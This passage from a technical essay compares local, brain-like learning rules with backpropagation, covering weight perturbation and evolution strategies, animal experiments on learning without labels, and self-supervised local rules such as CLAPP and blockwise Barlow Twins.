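A cosine of 0.001 corresponds to an angle of 89.94 degrees, so one trial in the larger network gives almost no information about which way to change the weights. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 333 trials with a thousand weights and 333,000 with a million. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for the same examples in one backward pass.

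Digit recognition gives an idea of how much slower weight perturbation is in practice. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports results for a network with the same layer sizes as the digit classifier described earlier, for which the formula gives a cosine of about 0.0035 per trial. After ten passes through the training data, weight perturbation reached 90.2% accuracy and backpropagation 97.4%. After about 450,000 updates on batches of 4,000 images, weight perturbation reached roughly 96.8%, close to backpropagation's early peak of 97.5 to 98%.

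The rule could learn the task, but it needed 1.8 billion image presentations, which would take 57 years at one image per second without a break. It did worse in deeper networks. With five hidden layers, its accuracy after ten passes was 73.1%, and longer training did not raise it to backpropagation's level.

### Why different labels would not help

This derivation does not involve labels. The error could be a wrong category, a bad prediction of the next moment or a missed meal, and the cosine would still depend only on N and k. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) checked this in simulation. The number of trials needed to reach a cosine of 0.95 grew in proportion to the number of weights, regardless of the task's complexity. Saying that brains do not learn from one-hot labels is therefore no defence of weight perturbation.

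That defence is stronger for other rules. In the simplified target propagation that Bartunov and colleagues tested, the last hidden layer's target has to come from the label. With ten categories, a one-hot label can take only ten values, which is very little information for setting the targets of a large layer. When the researchers added output units that carried more information about the image, the error on digits fell from 2.28% to 1.86% in a fully connected network but did not improve in a locally connected one. Labels may account for part of that rule's poor performance, so it matters to know why a rule failed.

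Perturbing the activity of units instead of the weights takes fewer trials, because a network has far fewer units than weights. In the same simulations, the number of trials needed with this method grew only with the square root of the number of weights. According to *An Educated Guess* (2026), the advantage shrinks when noise enters several layers at once, when one score covers a whole batch of examples, or when units share weights, as in a convolutional network. The general pattern was already known, and *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) credits work from 2003 with showing that backpropagation converges faster than either kind of perturbation.

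### Evolution strategies in large models

Recent work on language models seems to contradict the calculation. In an evolution strategy, a computer makes k randomly perturbed copies of a model, scores each one, and moves the original by the average of the perturbations, weighted by their scores. This is weight perturbation with k trials per update. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune already trained language models with up to 8 billion weights, and needed only 30 copies per update.

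One of their tests was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 31.2% to 66.8% accuracy. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods, which rely on backpropagation, reached 55.1% and 54.2%.

For 7 billion weights and 30 trials, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.00007. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves in a useful one, which is about the same ratio. The paper also reports that for much of the training, every perturbed copy scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving because the differences between the copies' scores still showed which directions were better.

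The calculation is therefore right about the angle, but a tiny cosine does not always mean slow learning. Dailey and colleagues explain this with a model of the expected gain from one update. For small perturbations and exact scores, it comes to

gain ≈ α|g| − (α²/2k) T

where α is the distance moved along the gradient, |g| is the gradient's length, and T is the total curvature, meaning how sharply the score bends downwards, summed over all N directions. The second term is the damage done by sideways movement.

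If the score curves equally in every direction, T is proportional to N, and the best possible gain is about k/N of what the true gradient would achieve. A network with a million weights would then learn about a million times more slowly from single trials. If the score curves in only r directions and is flat in the rest, the fraction is about k/r regardless of the number of weights, as long as k is much smaller than r. This is because moving sideways through the flat directions doesn't lower the score. Fine-tuned language models appear to have many such directions, since large random changes to their weights barely affect performance on the task.

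Sideways movement may still do harm elsewhere. *Hyper-ES* (2026) attributes unstable training to it, and *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports the loss of earlier abilities. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved some models with just two perturbed copies per update, but they claim this only for models that are already capable.

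Training from scratch is a closer parallel to the ImageNet tests, and the number of weights matters a lot there. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from random weights, using 1,048,576 perturbed copies per update. The model reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation with the same number of text sequences per update. But its training took around 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two models had different architectures. With only two copies per update, it did much worse.

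Their method, EGGROLL, reduces computing time by using perturbations with a simple structure, but it doesn't make the estimates any more accurate. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the squared error of the estimate, divided by the squared length of the gradient, is still slightly more than N/k.

*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, September 2026) compares ways to train language models of just 8.44 million weights from scratch, with about 150 GPU-hours for each run. Raising the number of perturbations per update from 64 to 1,024 left the test error at 2.00 nats per byte. Each update was more accurate, but there was time for fewer of them. Splitting the model into two parts, each with its own data and its own error, halved the number of weights each estimate covered and lowered the test error to 1.76.

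These results refute the claim that perturbation cannot train a network with billions of weights. They are much weaker evidence that a brain learns everything this way, because a computer can score a million copies of a model on the same text, whereas an animal has one brain and must try its perturbations one after another. Perturbation looks more plausible as a way to adjust a network that some other process has already organised.

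### Blaming something other than the rule

The main reply to this argument is that no one can predict a network's score from its learning rule alone. Predicting that a network will learn ImageNet also requires assuming that the architecture suits the rule, that the researchers tuned the network well and trained it for long enough, and that the task does not require the brain's other mechanisms. If the network fails, either the rule or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the failure alone does not show which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

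This reply is serious because researchers have overturned such failures before by making small changes to feedback alignment and target propagation. The 2018 scores were evidence only against particular versions of those rules.

Even the perturbation calculation rests on an assumption that may be false of brains, which is that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Recordings show that neural activity, including its random fluctuations, stays near a surface with relatively few dimensions, called the neural manifold. Kang and colleagues restricted the noise to this surface. If it has d dimensions and contains a fraction a of the gradient's squared length, the formula becomes

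cos ≈ √(a k/(k + d + 1))

The number of trials needed now depends on d instead of the number of units. For a layer of 1,000 units whose activity has 100 dimensions, with a = 0.8, the cosine after 100 trials is 0.63, compared with 0.30 for unrestricted noise. But the cosine can never exceed √a, no matter how many trials there are.

In experiments, restricting the noise brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to backpropagation's. On ImageNet, restricted noise beat unrestricted noise but still trailed backpropagation. The method was also no longer pure perturbation learning, because the noise trained feedback connections, which then carried errors to the hidden layers, and the output layer learned from exact gradients.

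A defender can explain away any learning rule's failure by blaming an assumption, so that explanation needs independent support. Kang and colleagues have such support because neuroscientists had independently measured low-dimensional activity, and the formula predicts how much restricting activity in this way should help. The claim that the brain must have something the model lacks yields no predictions until somebody names the missing mechanism and tests it.

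A matched run with backpropagation also makes it harder to blame the network for a learning rule's failure. In the locally connected ImageNet network, backpropagation classified about four times as many images correctly as feedback alignment did, so the network was capable of higher accuracy than feedback alignment reached. The architecture might still have suited one rule better than the other. A long run of failures across many architectures makes that explanation less likely, and Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that had matched backpropagation on full-size ImageNet. But most of those attempts shared assumptions, such as random starting weights and a label for every image, so they don't test whether the rules would still fail without those assumptions.

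Success is also limited evidence for a learning rule. Bartunov and colleagues argue that if an ordinary network learns a hard task with some rule, the rule is at least not what limits performance. That makes the rule a candidate. But several rules now come within a point of backpropagation on ImageNet, and they cannot all be the brain's main rule. Backpropagation does best, yet it copies weights in a way that no known synapse can. Accuracy cannot separate some of the candidates even in principle. For example, Abel and Ullman's paired-neuron rule can make exactly the same weight changes as backpropagation, in which case the two would get the same score on any dataset.

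## How much labelled instruction brains receive

In most of the tests described so far, the network received the correct label with every training image. Children and animals learn to see with far fewer labels, so a rule that fails these tests might still learn from the input a brain receives.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared how many labelled examples artificial networks and children receive. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than 10⁷ (ten million) labelled examples, each a question paired with its answer. Zador estimated that a year has about 10⁷ seconds, so a child would have to ask a question every second of her life to collect labels at a similar rate. Most of what a child sees comes without a label. Zador concluded that children do not rely mainly on supervised learning to categorise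 objects.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so a child asked ten million questions a year would have about three seconds for each, or 1.6 if she slept half the time, which is impossible. At one label a minute for twelve hours a day, she would collect 262,800 labels a year and match ImageNet's 1.28 million in just under five years. That would be exhausting but, unlike ten million a year, not absurd. Children recognise everyday objects well before the age of five, though, and a network usually goes through the same images many times. A hundred passes through ImageNet come to 128 million labelled presentations, or about four a second for a year.

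Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, consider it implausible that brains receive millions of labels, either over evolution or during childhood. In their view, this rules out label-trained networks as models of how the visual system develops, whether or not the brain uses some form of backpropagation. Because their objection is to the training objective and the data, it applies equally to networks that learn from labels by backpropagation and by a local rule.

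### Labels, rewards and prediction errors

A brain that gets few labels may still get plenty of other kinds of instruction, which differ in how much information they give the learner.

A label gives the digit network described earlier ten error values for each picture, one per output unit. A reward only scores what the learner did. If the network guesses 1 for a picture of a 7 and gets no reward, the missing reward shows that the guess was wrong but not which of the other nine digits was right. A prediction error is the difference between the learner's predicted and actual sensory input. A network given the top half of the 7 and trained to predict the bottom half would get 392 error values, one for each remaining pixel, without anyone having to label the picture.

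Labels, rewards and prediction errors can overlap. When there are only two options, a missing reward reveals the right answer as clearly as a label would. Animals also predict rewards, and the difference between the expected and actual reward is a prediction error too. But this error is a single number about the outcome, with no detail about the scene.

### Mice with and without rewards

Neurons in visual cortex change their responses as an animal learns a visual task, and researchers have usually attributed this change to the task. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) tested that interpretation by giving some mice the same visual experience without the task.

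The mice ran on a floating ball with their heads held still, surrounded by screens that showed virtual corridors four metres long. Crops from large photographs of natural textures, such as leaves or circles, covered the walls. One group of thirsty mice could get water in one corridor but not in the other, and after about two weeks they licked in anticipation mainly in the rewarded one. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never got water there. A third group saw only striped patterns called gratings, as a control for the effect of the virtual corridors themselves.

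Before and after this experience, the researchers recorded from between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once. The recordings covered the primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and the higher visual areas around it. For each neuron they calculated how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂)/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's mean activities in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of that activity. A neuron counted as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 or at most −0.3. This threshold is low. If the activity followed a bell curve with the same spread in both corridors, one reading from a neuron with a d′ of 0.3 would identify the corridor only about 56% of the time. But other thresholds gave the same pattern.

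After learning, the medial areas, towards the midline of the brain, had many more selective neurons. The increase appeared in rewarded mice (p = 0.007) and unrewarded mice (p = 0.0003), but not in the mice that had seen gratings (p = 0.32). The share of selective neurons in V1 hardly changed in any group.

These comparisons used four rewarded mice, nine unrewarded mice and three that saw gratings. The researchers did not correct for testing four regions in three groups. A strict correction multiplies each p-value by twelve, which gives 0.004 for the unrewarded mice and 0.09 for the rewarded ones. The evidence for a change is stronger in the unrewarded mice, perhaps because there were more of them. With only four rewarded mice, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate extra effect of reward.

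A later stage of the experiment strengthens the case against labels. The researchers added a corridor showing a different crop of the same leaf photograph and never gave water there. The task mice licked in it at first, then learned not to. In the medial areas of these mice, more neurons distinguished the two leaf patterns than in mice with no experience of the corridors. The same was true of the unrewarded mice. They had received no label or reward that differed between the two patterns, so their neurons must have learned the difference from the images.

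Reward did affect activity in the anterior areas, towards the front of the visual cortex. Some neurons there became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick. In the new leaf corridor, before the mice had learned that it held no water, these neurons were more active on runs when the mouse licked. This activity looks like a reward prediction signal, and Zhong and colleagues found it only in the task mice. They suggest that the brain may need this signal for supervised or reinforcement learning.

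If exposure without reward builds useful features, it should also make later learning faster. To test this, the researchers let 11 new mice run through textured corridors and seven others through corridors with gratings for ten days without rewards. Five mice had no such exposure. All 23 then trained on a rewarded task for five days. On the second day, the first on which the mice had to lick to get water, the texture group distinguished the corridors better than the unexposed group (p = 0.006) and the grating group (p = 0.03). By the fifth day all three groups did well, so exposure affected how fast the mice learned but not their final performance.

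Part of that head start may have come from being used to the apparatus. On the first day, when water arrived automatically, the texture and grating groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from the unexposed mice. The evidence that seeing the textures themselves helped comes mainly from comparing the texture and grating groups on the second day.

The recorded mice were all adult or nearly adult, between 2 and 11 months old, and the experiment used only four textures. It shows that a mature visual cortex adapts to new patterns without reward, but not whether a young cortex first learns to see in the same way. Two of the mice had grown up in complete darkness and their recordings looked no different from the rest, but two animals are too few to answer that question.

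### Swapped objects in monkeys and people

Telling two wall patterns apart is much easier than recognising an object at any distance and from any angle. Neurons in the primate inferior temporal cortex (IT) come close to doing the harder task. A neuron that prefers one object to another usually keeps that preference when the objects change size or position. One explanation is that the brain learns this from which images appear close together in time. Objects rarely turn into other objects, so two images seen in quick succession probably show the same object.

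Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, tested this by breaking the regularity. At each of 27 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, they picked one object that the neurons responded to strongly and another that they responded to less. When the monkey looked at one of the objects, the image stayed the same for a tenth of a second and then changed size. At one chosen size, the object was also swapped for the other, so a medium-sized picture of the preferred object might turn into a large picture of the less preferred one. At a different size, the object stayed the same and only its size changed.

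If the brain groups images that appear close together in time, the neurons' responses to the two objects should become more alike at the swapped size only, and that is what happened. Over two to three hours, each monkey saw 800 to 1,600 swaps. At the swapped size, the difference between the responses to the two objects shrank by about nine spikes per second for every 800 swaps. At the other size, it did not change significantly (p = 0.89). In further experiments, the effect also appeared when the images changed smoothly, as they do in natural scenes. Unswapped sequences could also make a neuron tolerant of changes in size or position when it had not been before.

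People respond in a similar way. Jia and colleagues showed 174 people swapped and unswapped sequences of faces online and tested how well they could tell the faces apart. Swapped sequences made people worse at distinguishing the faces at the affected size, and unswapped sequences made them better. A model whose learning rate came from the monkey recordings predicted the direction, size and time course of these changes fairly well.

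The monkeys did get rewards during these experiments, which complicates the claim that they learned without any. Li and DiCarlo (2012), in *Neuronal Learning of Invariant Object Representation in the Ventral Visual Stream*, therefore varied the size of the reward and whether it coincided with the images. Learning went on at the same rate in every case, even when the monkey's task did not require it to attend to the objects. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (2014), a review of research on pigeons, argues that an animal might still need some reward to learn at all. This is a fair objection, but the reward never indicated which images belonged together, so the neurons could have learned the false pairing only from the order of the images.

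Learning from temporal contiguity may not occur throughout visual cortex. Crijns, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity*, tried a similar swap on V1 neurons in eight rats. They used gratings that changed in both spacing and angle, and the neurons' preferences for particular angles persisted. The species, brain area and stimuli all differed from those in the monkey work, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

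### What reward adds

Reward does affect V1 in some experiments. In *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) showed mice a single grating for 15 minutes a day over five days, with nine mice in each group. The share of neurons tuned to that grating rose in mice that learned to earn water in a virtual corridor lined with the grating. The share did not change significantly in mice that ran through the corridor without a water reward, and it fell in mice that watched the grating drift across a screen at a fixed rate.

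This conflicts less than it may seem with the results of Zhong and colleagues, who found most of their changes in higher areas and little change in V1. The share also rose in mice that got water at random times, which is more revealing because they could not have learned from that water how to respond. Reward may have made the cortex more ready to learn from whatever the animal was seeing, rather than supplying the right answer.

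Reward can also change IT. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) trained three monkeys to match pictures of eight objects, such as an elephant and a chair, and rewarded each correct choice. Each choice was between two objects, so a monkey that got no reward could infer that the other object was right. The researchers compared IT activity in these monkeys with that in three untrained monkeys. The typical recording site was 63% more selective for the objects in the trained monkeys, and a simple classifier reading all the sites distinguished the objects about 23% better by a measure like d′.

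Those gains were small compared with the improvement in the monkeys' behaviour. IT in untrained monkeys already held enough information to support the trained monkeys' performance, so most of the learning probably took place in areas that read out IT's activity. In that respect, the monkeys' learning resembled training a linear probe.

### The case that brains are supervised after all

Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, argues that this criticism underestimates how much supervision brains get. Parents point at things and name them. Children learn broad categories such as "dog" before particular breeds, in an order that other people help set. Young zebra finches rely on feedback from adult females as they learn to sing. Toddlers also get immediate physical feedback when they lose their balance or miss a cup. Further supervision comes from the agreement between sight,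 sound and touch, and from how slowly the visual scene changes. Hernandez-Garcia compares what evolution has supplied to a pre-trained model, with natural selection as the supervisor.

The no free lunch theorem shows that no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen examples when performance is averaged over all possible datasets. Every successful learner must therefore start with some assumptions about the world. Hernandez-Garcia counts such prior knowledge as supervision and concludes that "purely unsupervised learning is an illusion".

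This definition is so broad that even Hebbian learning counts as supervised, so it cannot distinguish training on ImageNet from running through a corridor. Most of the examples are not labels in the narrower sense. A fall works like a bad reward. A slowly changing scene, or a sound that matches a sight, gives the brain something to predict. Natural selection is closest to a reward, because it depends on the offspring an animal leaves over its whole life and provides no labels for individual objects. Only naming resembles the labels a network gets from ImageNet, and Hernandez-Garcia accepts that we do not see a class label on every object.

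Naming may still supply more labelled views than Zador's arithmetic implies. A parent who says "dog" while a child watches one run across a park has labelled many different views with one word. If each naming covered 50 views, ten million labelled views would take 200,000 namings. Over a year, that is about 550 a day, or one every 80 seconds in a twelve-hour day. This is still a lot of talk, but far less than a question every three seconds. However, this reduction depends on the brain already treating successive views as the same object, and the swap experiments suggest that it learns to do this from the order of images alone.

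Hernandez-Garcia's claim that labels speed up learning and that people look for them is better supported. Someone learning to recognise trees makes faster progress with an expert friend, and someone learning a language can look a word up in a dictionary. But these learners already see well and are adding names to things they can tell apart. These examples show that a few labels help late in learning, and visual cortex could still have learned most of its features without them.

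### Several rules fit the same evidence

The experiments on mice and monkeys, together with the shortage of labels in childhood, are strong evidence against labels as the main training signal for visual cortex. They are much weaker evidence about how the cortex works out which synapses to change. The swap result requires only that neurons come to respond alike to images that follow each other. Backpropagation could produce this in a network trained to give successive images similar responses. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* (2023) reproduces the effect with a rule that combines Hebbian learning with learning from predictions.

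The changes that Sörensen and colleagues found in trained monkeys are similarly ambiguous. The researchers took networks already trained on large image collections and trained them further on the monkeys' task. Of the 208 networks that then performed as well as the monkeys, 59 also matched the changes in IT on all three of the study's measures. Networks first trained with labels matched about as often as those first trained without them, so the comparison does not show which kind of initial training better resembles how the monkeys' brains first learned. All the networks learned the task by gradient descent, so the study did not test whether a local rule would match the monkeys just as well.

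## How local rules perform when the labels are removed

If the visual cortex learns mostly without labels, a fairer test of a brain-like rule would remove the labels and measure whether its performance gap with backpropagation shrinks. It plausibly would, because a rule that cannot send errors back through the network is poorly suited to learning from labels.

### What a label tells each layer

An ImageNet label names one of 1,000 categories, so it carries at most log₂(1000) ≈ 10 bits of information. The image has about 150,000 values, or 1.2 million bits before compression. All 1.28 million training labels would fit in 1.6 megabytes. With ten categories, as in CIFAR-10, a label carries at most 3.3 bits.

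This shortage of information in the labels cannot explain the accuracy gap by itself, because backpropagation does well with the same labels. The difference is in how the information reaches the early layers. The label enters at the top of the network, and backpropagation turns it into a separate error signal for every hidden unit. Unless a learning rule carries label information down, the early layers receive no information about which of their features helped.

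*A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2015) made this argument precise. The slope of the network's error with respect to a hidden weight is the average, over all training examples, of h_i δ_j, the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's error signal. At the best weights, this average is zero for every hidden weight. Since δ_j depends on the labels, the best hidden weights must depend on them too. But a rule that uses only the two units' activities and the current weight produces the same hidden weights whatever the labels are.

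A local rule that learns without labels would give identical hidden layers to a network that must sort photographs by the animal in them and one that must sort the same photographs by whether they were taken indoors. Those layers are unlikely to be the best for either task. Baldi and Sadowski say that their result holds "in most cases", since a very simple task might not need specialised hidden layers. In their simulations, a single unit could learn 104 of the 256 possible yes-or-no functions of three inputs, and adding a hidden layer that learned without targets made all 256 learnable. They could not get similar schemes to work on handwritten digits, however they tuned them. They concluded that learning complex functions well requires a physical channel that carries information about the targets to the deep layers.

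*A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) supports this conclusion. It used a computer search to find rules for small three-layer networks. The search combined simple products of nearby quantities, such as a layer's input, output and weights, and kept the combinations that most improved the whole network. In classification, rules that could also use quantities from the next layer clearly beat rules confined to a single layer. The extra access brought no such advantage when the network had to reconstruct its input. This makes sense because the target in reconstruction is the input, which the first layer already receives.

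The networks were tiny, and their input was a single row of 28 pixels from each digit. Still, the results suggest that a local rule can avoid the problem in two ways. It can give every layer the label, as local losses do, or use an objective whose target each layer can compute itself.

### Richer targets for target propagation

A rule that does have a backward path can still suffer from uninformative labels. The extra output units that Bartunov and colleagues added to simplified target propagation, which helped a little on digits, helped much more on CIFAR-10. These 512 auxiliary units computed random features of the last hidden layer's activity, and the target for that layer became

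ĥ = h − g(o, z) + g(ô, z)

where h is the hidden layer's actual activity, o is the network's answer, ô is the correct label, z is the activity of the auxiliary units, and g is the reverse step. If the network mistakes a white dog for a cat, the reverse connections estimate the hidden activity for a cat with these features and for a dog with the same features. The difference between the two estimates is then added to the actual activity. The auxiliary units carry no information about the right answer, but they let the target reflect the particular image as well as its category.

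Richer targets cut the fully connected network's test error from 54.27% to 45.40%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap with backpropagation (41.32%). The network's error on the training images fell from 48.65% to zero.

The improvement was smaller in the locally connected network, where the test error fell from 45.66% to 40.21%. Backpropagation reached 32.41%, so most of the original gap must have had another cause. Feedback alignment did almost as well as backpropagation in the fully connected network with ordinary labels. Uninformative labels therefore handicap this kind of target propagation in particular, and a defence of it based on the labels may not work for other rules.

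### Learning from what the eyes do next

Training without labels requires another objective. *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (Illing, Ventura and colleagues, 2020) proposed one based on eye movements. While an animal watches an eagle, successive images on its retina show the same object, but when its eyes jump to an elephant, the next image shows a different one. The proposed rule, CLAPP (contrastive, local and predictive plasticity), trains each layer to distinguish these two situations.

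A single update works as follows:

1. The layer responds to the current image. Connections between its neurons use this response to predict each neuron's activity a moment later. The prediction for neuron j is p_j. It arrives at the neuron's outer branches, where it affects learning but not the neuron's activity.
2. The next image arrives, and neuron j responds with activity z_j. The layer's score, u, is the sum of z_j p_j over all its neurons, so it is high when the response matches the prediction.
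3. A signal y goes out to the whole network. It is +1 if the eyes stayed on the same object and −1 if they jumped. The layer's loss is max(0, 1 − yu), which is zero once the score is at least 1 for a steady gaze or at most −1 after a jump.
4. If the loss is above zero, each forward weight changes by

Δw_ij = γ p_j f′(a_j) h_i

As in backpropagation, h_i is the sending neuron's activity and f′(a_j) is the receiving neuron's slope. The factor γ is +η after a steady gaze, −η after the eyes jump, and zero if the layer was already right by a sufficient margin. With a learning rate η of 0.1, a prediction of 0.5, a slope of 1 and a sending neuron's activity of 0.8, the weight rises by 0.04 after a steady gaze and falls by 0.04 after a jump.

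The prediction weights follow a simpler Hebbian rule, in which each weight changes by γ times the product of one neuron's earlier activity and the other's later activity. Another update adjusts the forward weights of the neurons that made the prediction, using connections that run in the opposite direction. All the quantities are available at the synapse, at the receiving neuron or through the broadcast signal, so no error has to pass between layers.

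The jumps prevent a failure called collapse. If a layer only had to make its responses predictable, it could give the same useless response to every image. In CLAPP, a constant response would produce the same score u whether or not the eyes had jumped. If the two cases were equally common, the average loss would be at least ((1 − u) + (1 + u))/2 = 1, which is no better than the loss from a score of zero. The layer can only get a lower loss by responding differently to different objects.

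The broadcast factor γ has only three possible values, so it carries less than two bits per step, which is less than a CIFAR-10 label carries. The rest of the teaching signal comes from the layer's own recent activity. This rule doesn't need a more informative outside signal, as long as every layer can compute a target.

### Does the gap shrink?

Illing and colleagues compared training with and without labels in the same types of network, which gives a fairly direct answer. For images they used STL-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, most of them unlabelled. They cut each photograph into patches and presented these one after another to imitate a sequence in time. For speech, the test was to identify 41 speech sounds. The table gives accuracies in per cent, mostly from linear probes:

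| Training | Photographs | Speech sounds |
|---|---|---|
| With labels, end-to-end | 73.2 | 77.7 |
| With labels, each layer separately | 66.3 | 73.4 |
| Without labels, end-to-end | 80.3 | 62.8 |
| Without labels, each layer separately | 75.0 | 61.7 |
| Untrained network | 21.8 | 27.7 |

Without labels, the gap between training layers separately and letting errors travel between them shrank from 6.9 to 5.3 points on photographs and from 4.3 to 1.1 points on speech. Few of the photographs were labelled, so unlabelled training had much more data to learn from, and it did better than labelled training there. On speech it did far worse than labelled training, whether or not errors could travel between layers. A small gap between the two methods can therefore mean that both learned rather little.

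The unlabelled rows also use a convenient version of CLAPP that compares each input with 16 others at once. The full rule, which processes one input at a time and does not copy weights, reached 73.6% on photographs. Stopping errors from passing between layers caused most of its loss of accuracy, and the other changes that made it more realistic reduced accuracy only slightly.

Accuracy still rose with each layer until it levelled off at the fifth and sixth, whereas training each layer separately with labels brought no improvement after the fourth. One likely reason is that when every layer is trained to identify the object, early layers discard details that later layers could have used.

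### A Hebbian answer to collapse

CLAPP requires synapses to reverse the direction of learning at every jump of the eyes, and it is unclear whether real synapses can do this. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes latent predictive learning, which avoids collapse without comparing different objects. A weight changes at the rate

dw/dt = η h f′(a) [ −dz/dt + (λ/σ²)(z − z̄) ]

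where h is the sending neuron's activity, z is the receiving neuron's activity, z̄ is its recent average, σ² is its recent variance, and λ sets the balance between the two terms in the square brackets.

The first term, −dz/dt, is predictive. It opposes changes in the neuron's activity, so images seen in quick succession come to produce similar responses. On its own, it would lead to collapse, where the neuron responds the same way to every image. The second term, which is Hebbian, pushes activity away from its recent average and so keeps the neuron responsive to differences between images.

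Dividing by the variance keeps the two terms in balance. The closer a neuron comes to a constant response, the more strongly the Hebbian term pushes it to vary. For example, a neuron's activity might be one above its average and rising at 0.5 per unit of time, with λ = 1. If its variance is 4, the terms add up to −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, and its active synapses weaken. If its activity has hardly varied lately and the variance is only 0.5, they add up to −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and the same synapses strengthen.

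In a network with many neurons, a third term discourages neurons in the same layer from all learning the same feature. With all three terms, a linear probe on STL-10 reached 63.2% accuracy. Without the predictive term it reached 27.0%, below the 31.6% of a classifier applied directly to the pixels. Removing either of the other two terms had a similar effect. The predictive term therefore adds something that Hebbian learning could not in these networks.

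Training end-to-end with backpropagation on the same objective raised accuracy from 63.2% to 72.5% on STL-10 and from 59.4% to 70.4% on CIFAR-10. These gaps arose even though the features were trained without labels, so removing labels does not eliminate the credit assignment problem.

### When a layer can stand in for the whole network

In *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?*, Wu, Delrocq and colleagues (2026) asked when a layer's own objective produces the same weight changes as an objective at the top of the network. They proved that the weight changes match exactly under strict conditions. Every layer must compute only weighted sums, have the same number of neurons as the others, and have orthonormal weights, so that the layer rotates or reflects the pattern of activity without stretching it.

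The proof works because rotating two patterns together does not change how alike they are. A comparison between the responses to two images therefore comes out the same in every layer. If B is the table of prediction weights that is best for the top layer, and M is the combined effect of all the layers above layer l, then the best table for layer l is

B_l = Mᵀ B M

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. By learning good prediction weights of its own, layer l takes account of everything above it without receiving any error signal.

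Real networks break these conditions, since they have curved activation functions and layers of different sizes. In simulations, the match between local and end-to-end changes became worse as the researchers dropped each condition, especially in the early layers. They used the theory to look for changes that would bring the two closer together. The most effective was to give CLAPP separate prediction weights for different parts of the image, because the error signals in backpropagation also differ from place to place. They called the result CLAPP++. Linear probes gave these accuracies, in per cent:

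| Training | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPP++ without separate weights for each part of the image | 73.21 | 75.10 | 28.18 |
| CLAPP++ | 80.51 | 78.66 | 36.63 |
| CLAPP++ with additional feedback from the top layer | 81.18 | 79.62 | 37.78 |
| Same objective, end-to-end backpropagation | 80.49 | 80.36 | 37.55 |

CLAPP++ came within two points of backpropagation on all three datasets, even though no errors travelled between layers. Adding feedback from the top layer brought it slightly closer on STL-10 and put it a little ahead on the other two. That version is less strictly local, but the feedback is the top layer's ordinary activity and needs no separate network for errors.

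The result is better evidence about local credit assignment than about absolute performance. The researchers note that their backpropagation baseline was not the best available and that residual networks and more elaborate output stages should improve it. A plain convolutional network that gets only 37% on Tiny ImageNet may be too limited to reveal the difference between the rules.

Wu, Delrocq and colleagues also observe that in earlier work, local rules fell further behind backpropagation without labels than with them. This seems to contradict the comparison by Illing and colleagues because it concerns different rules. Many of the rules that succeed on labelled data, such as feedback alignment with learned feedback weights, still send errors down through the network, while CLAPP and latent predictive learning do not.

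### Training a large network in four pieces

The best result on full-size ImageNet comes from a less local method. It uses an objective called Barlow Twins, which starts from two randomly distorted copies of each image. The network processes both copies, and the computer calculates C_ij, the correlation across many images between feature i of one copy and feature j of the other. The loss is

Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

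The first sum is small when each feature responds similarly to both copies, and the second is small when different features carry different information. The loss also discourages collapse, because a feature that gave the same response to every image could not have a correlation of 1.

*Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale* (Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) divided a 50-layer residual network into its four main blocks and trained each with its own Barlow Twins loss. No error signal crossed from one block to another. A linear probe on ImageNet reached 70.48% accuracy, compared with 71.57% for end-to-end training. A network can evidently learn good features for classifying a thousand categories without labels and without sending errors through its full depth.

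This does not show that a synapse-local or layer-local rule can do the same, because backpropagation still assigned credit through the many layers inside each block. The brain would need some way to do this too. But if the cortex could approximate backpropagation over a short distance, errors might not have to travel all the way from its highest areas to its lowest.

### Wide layers

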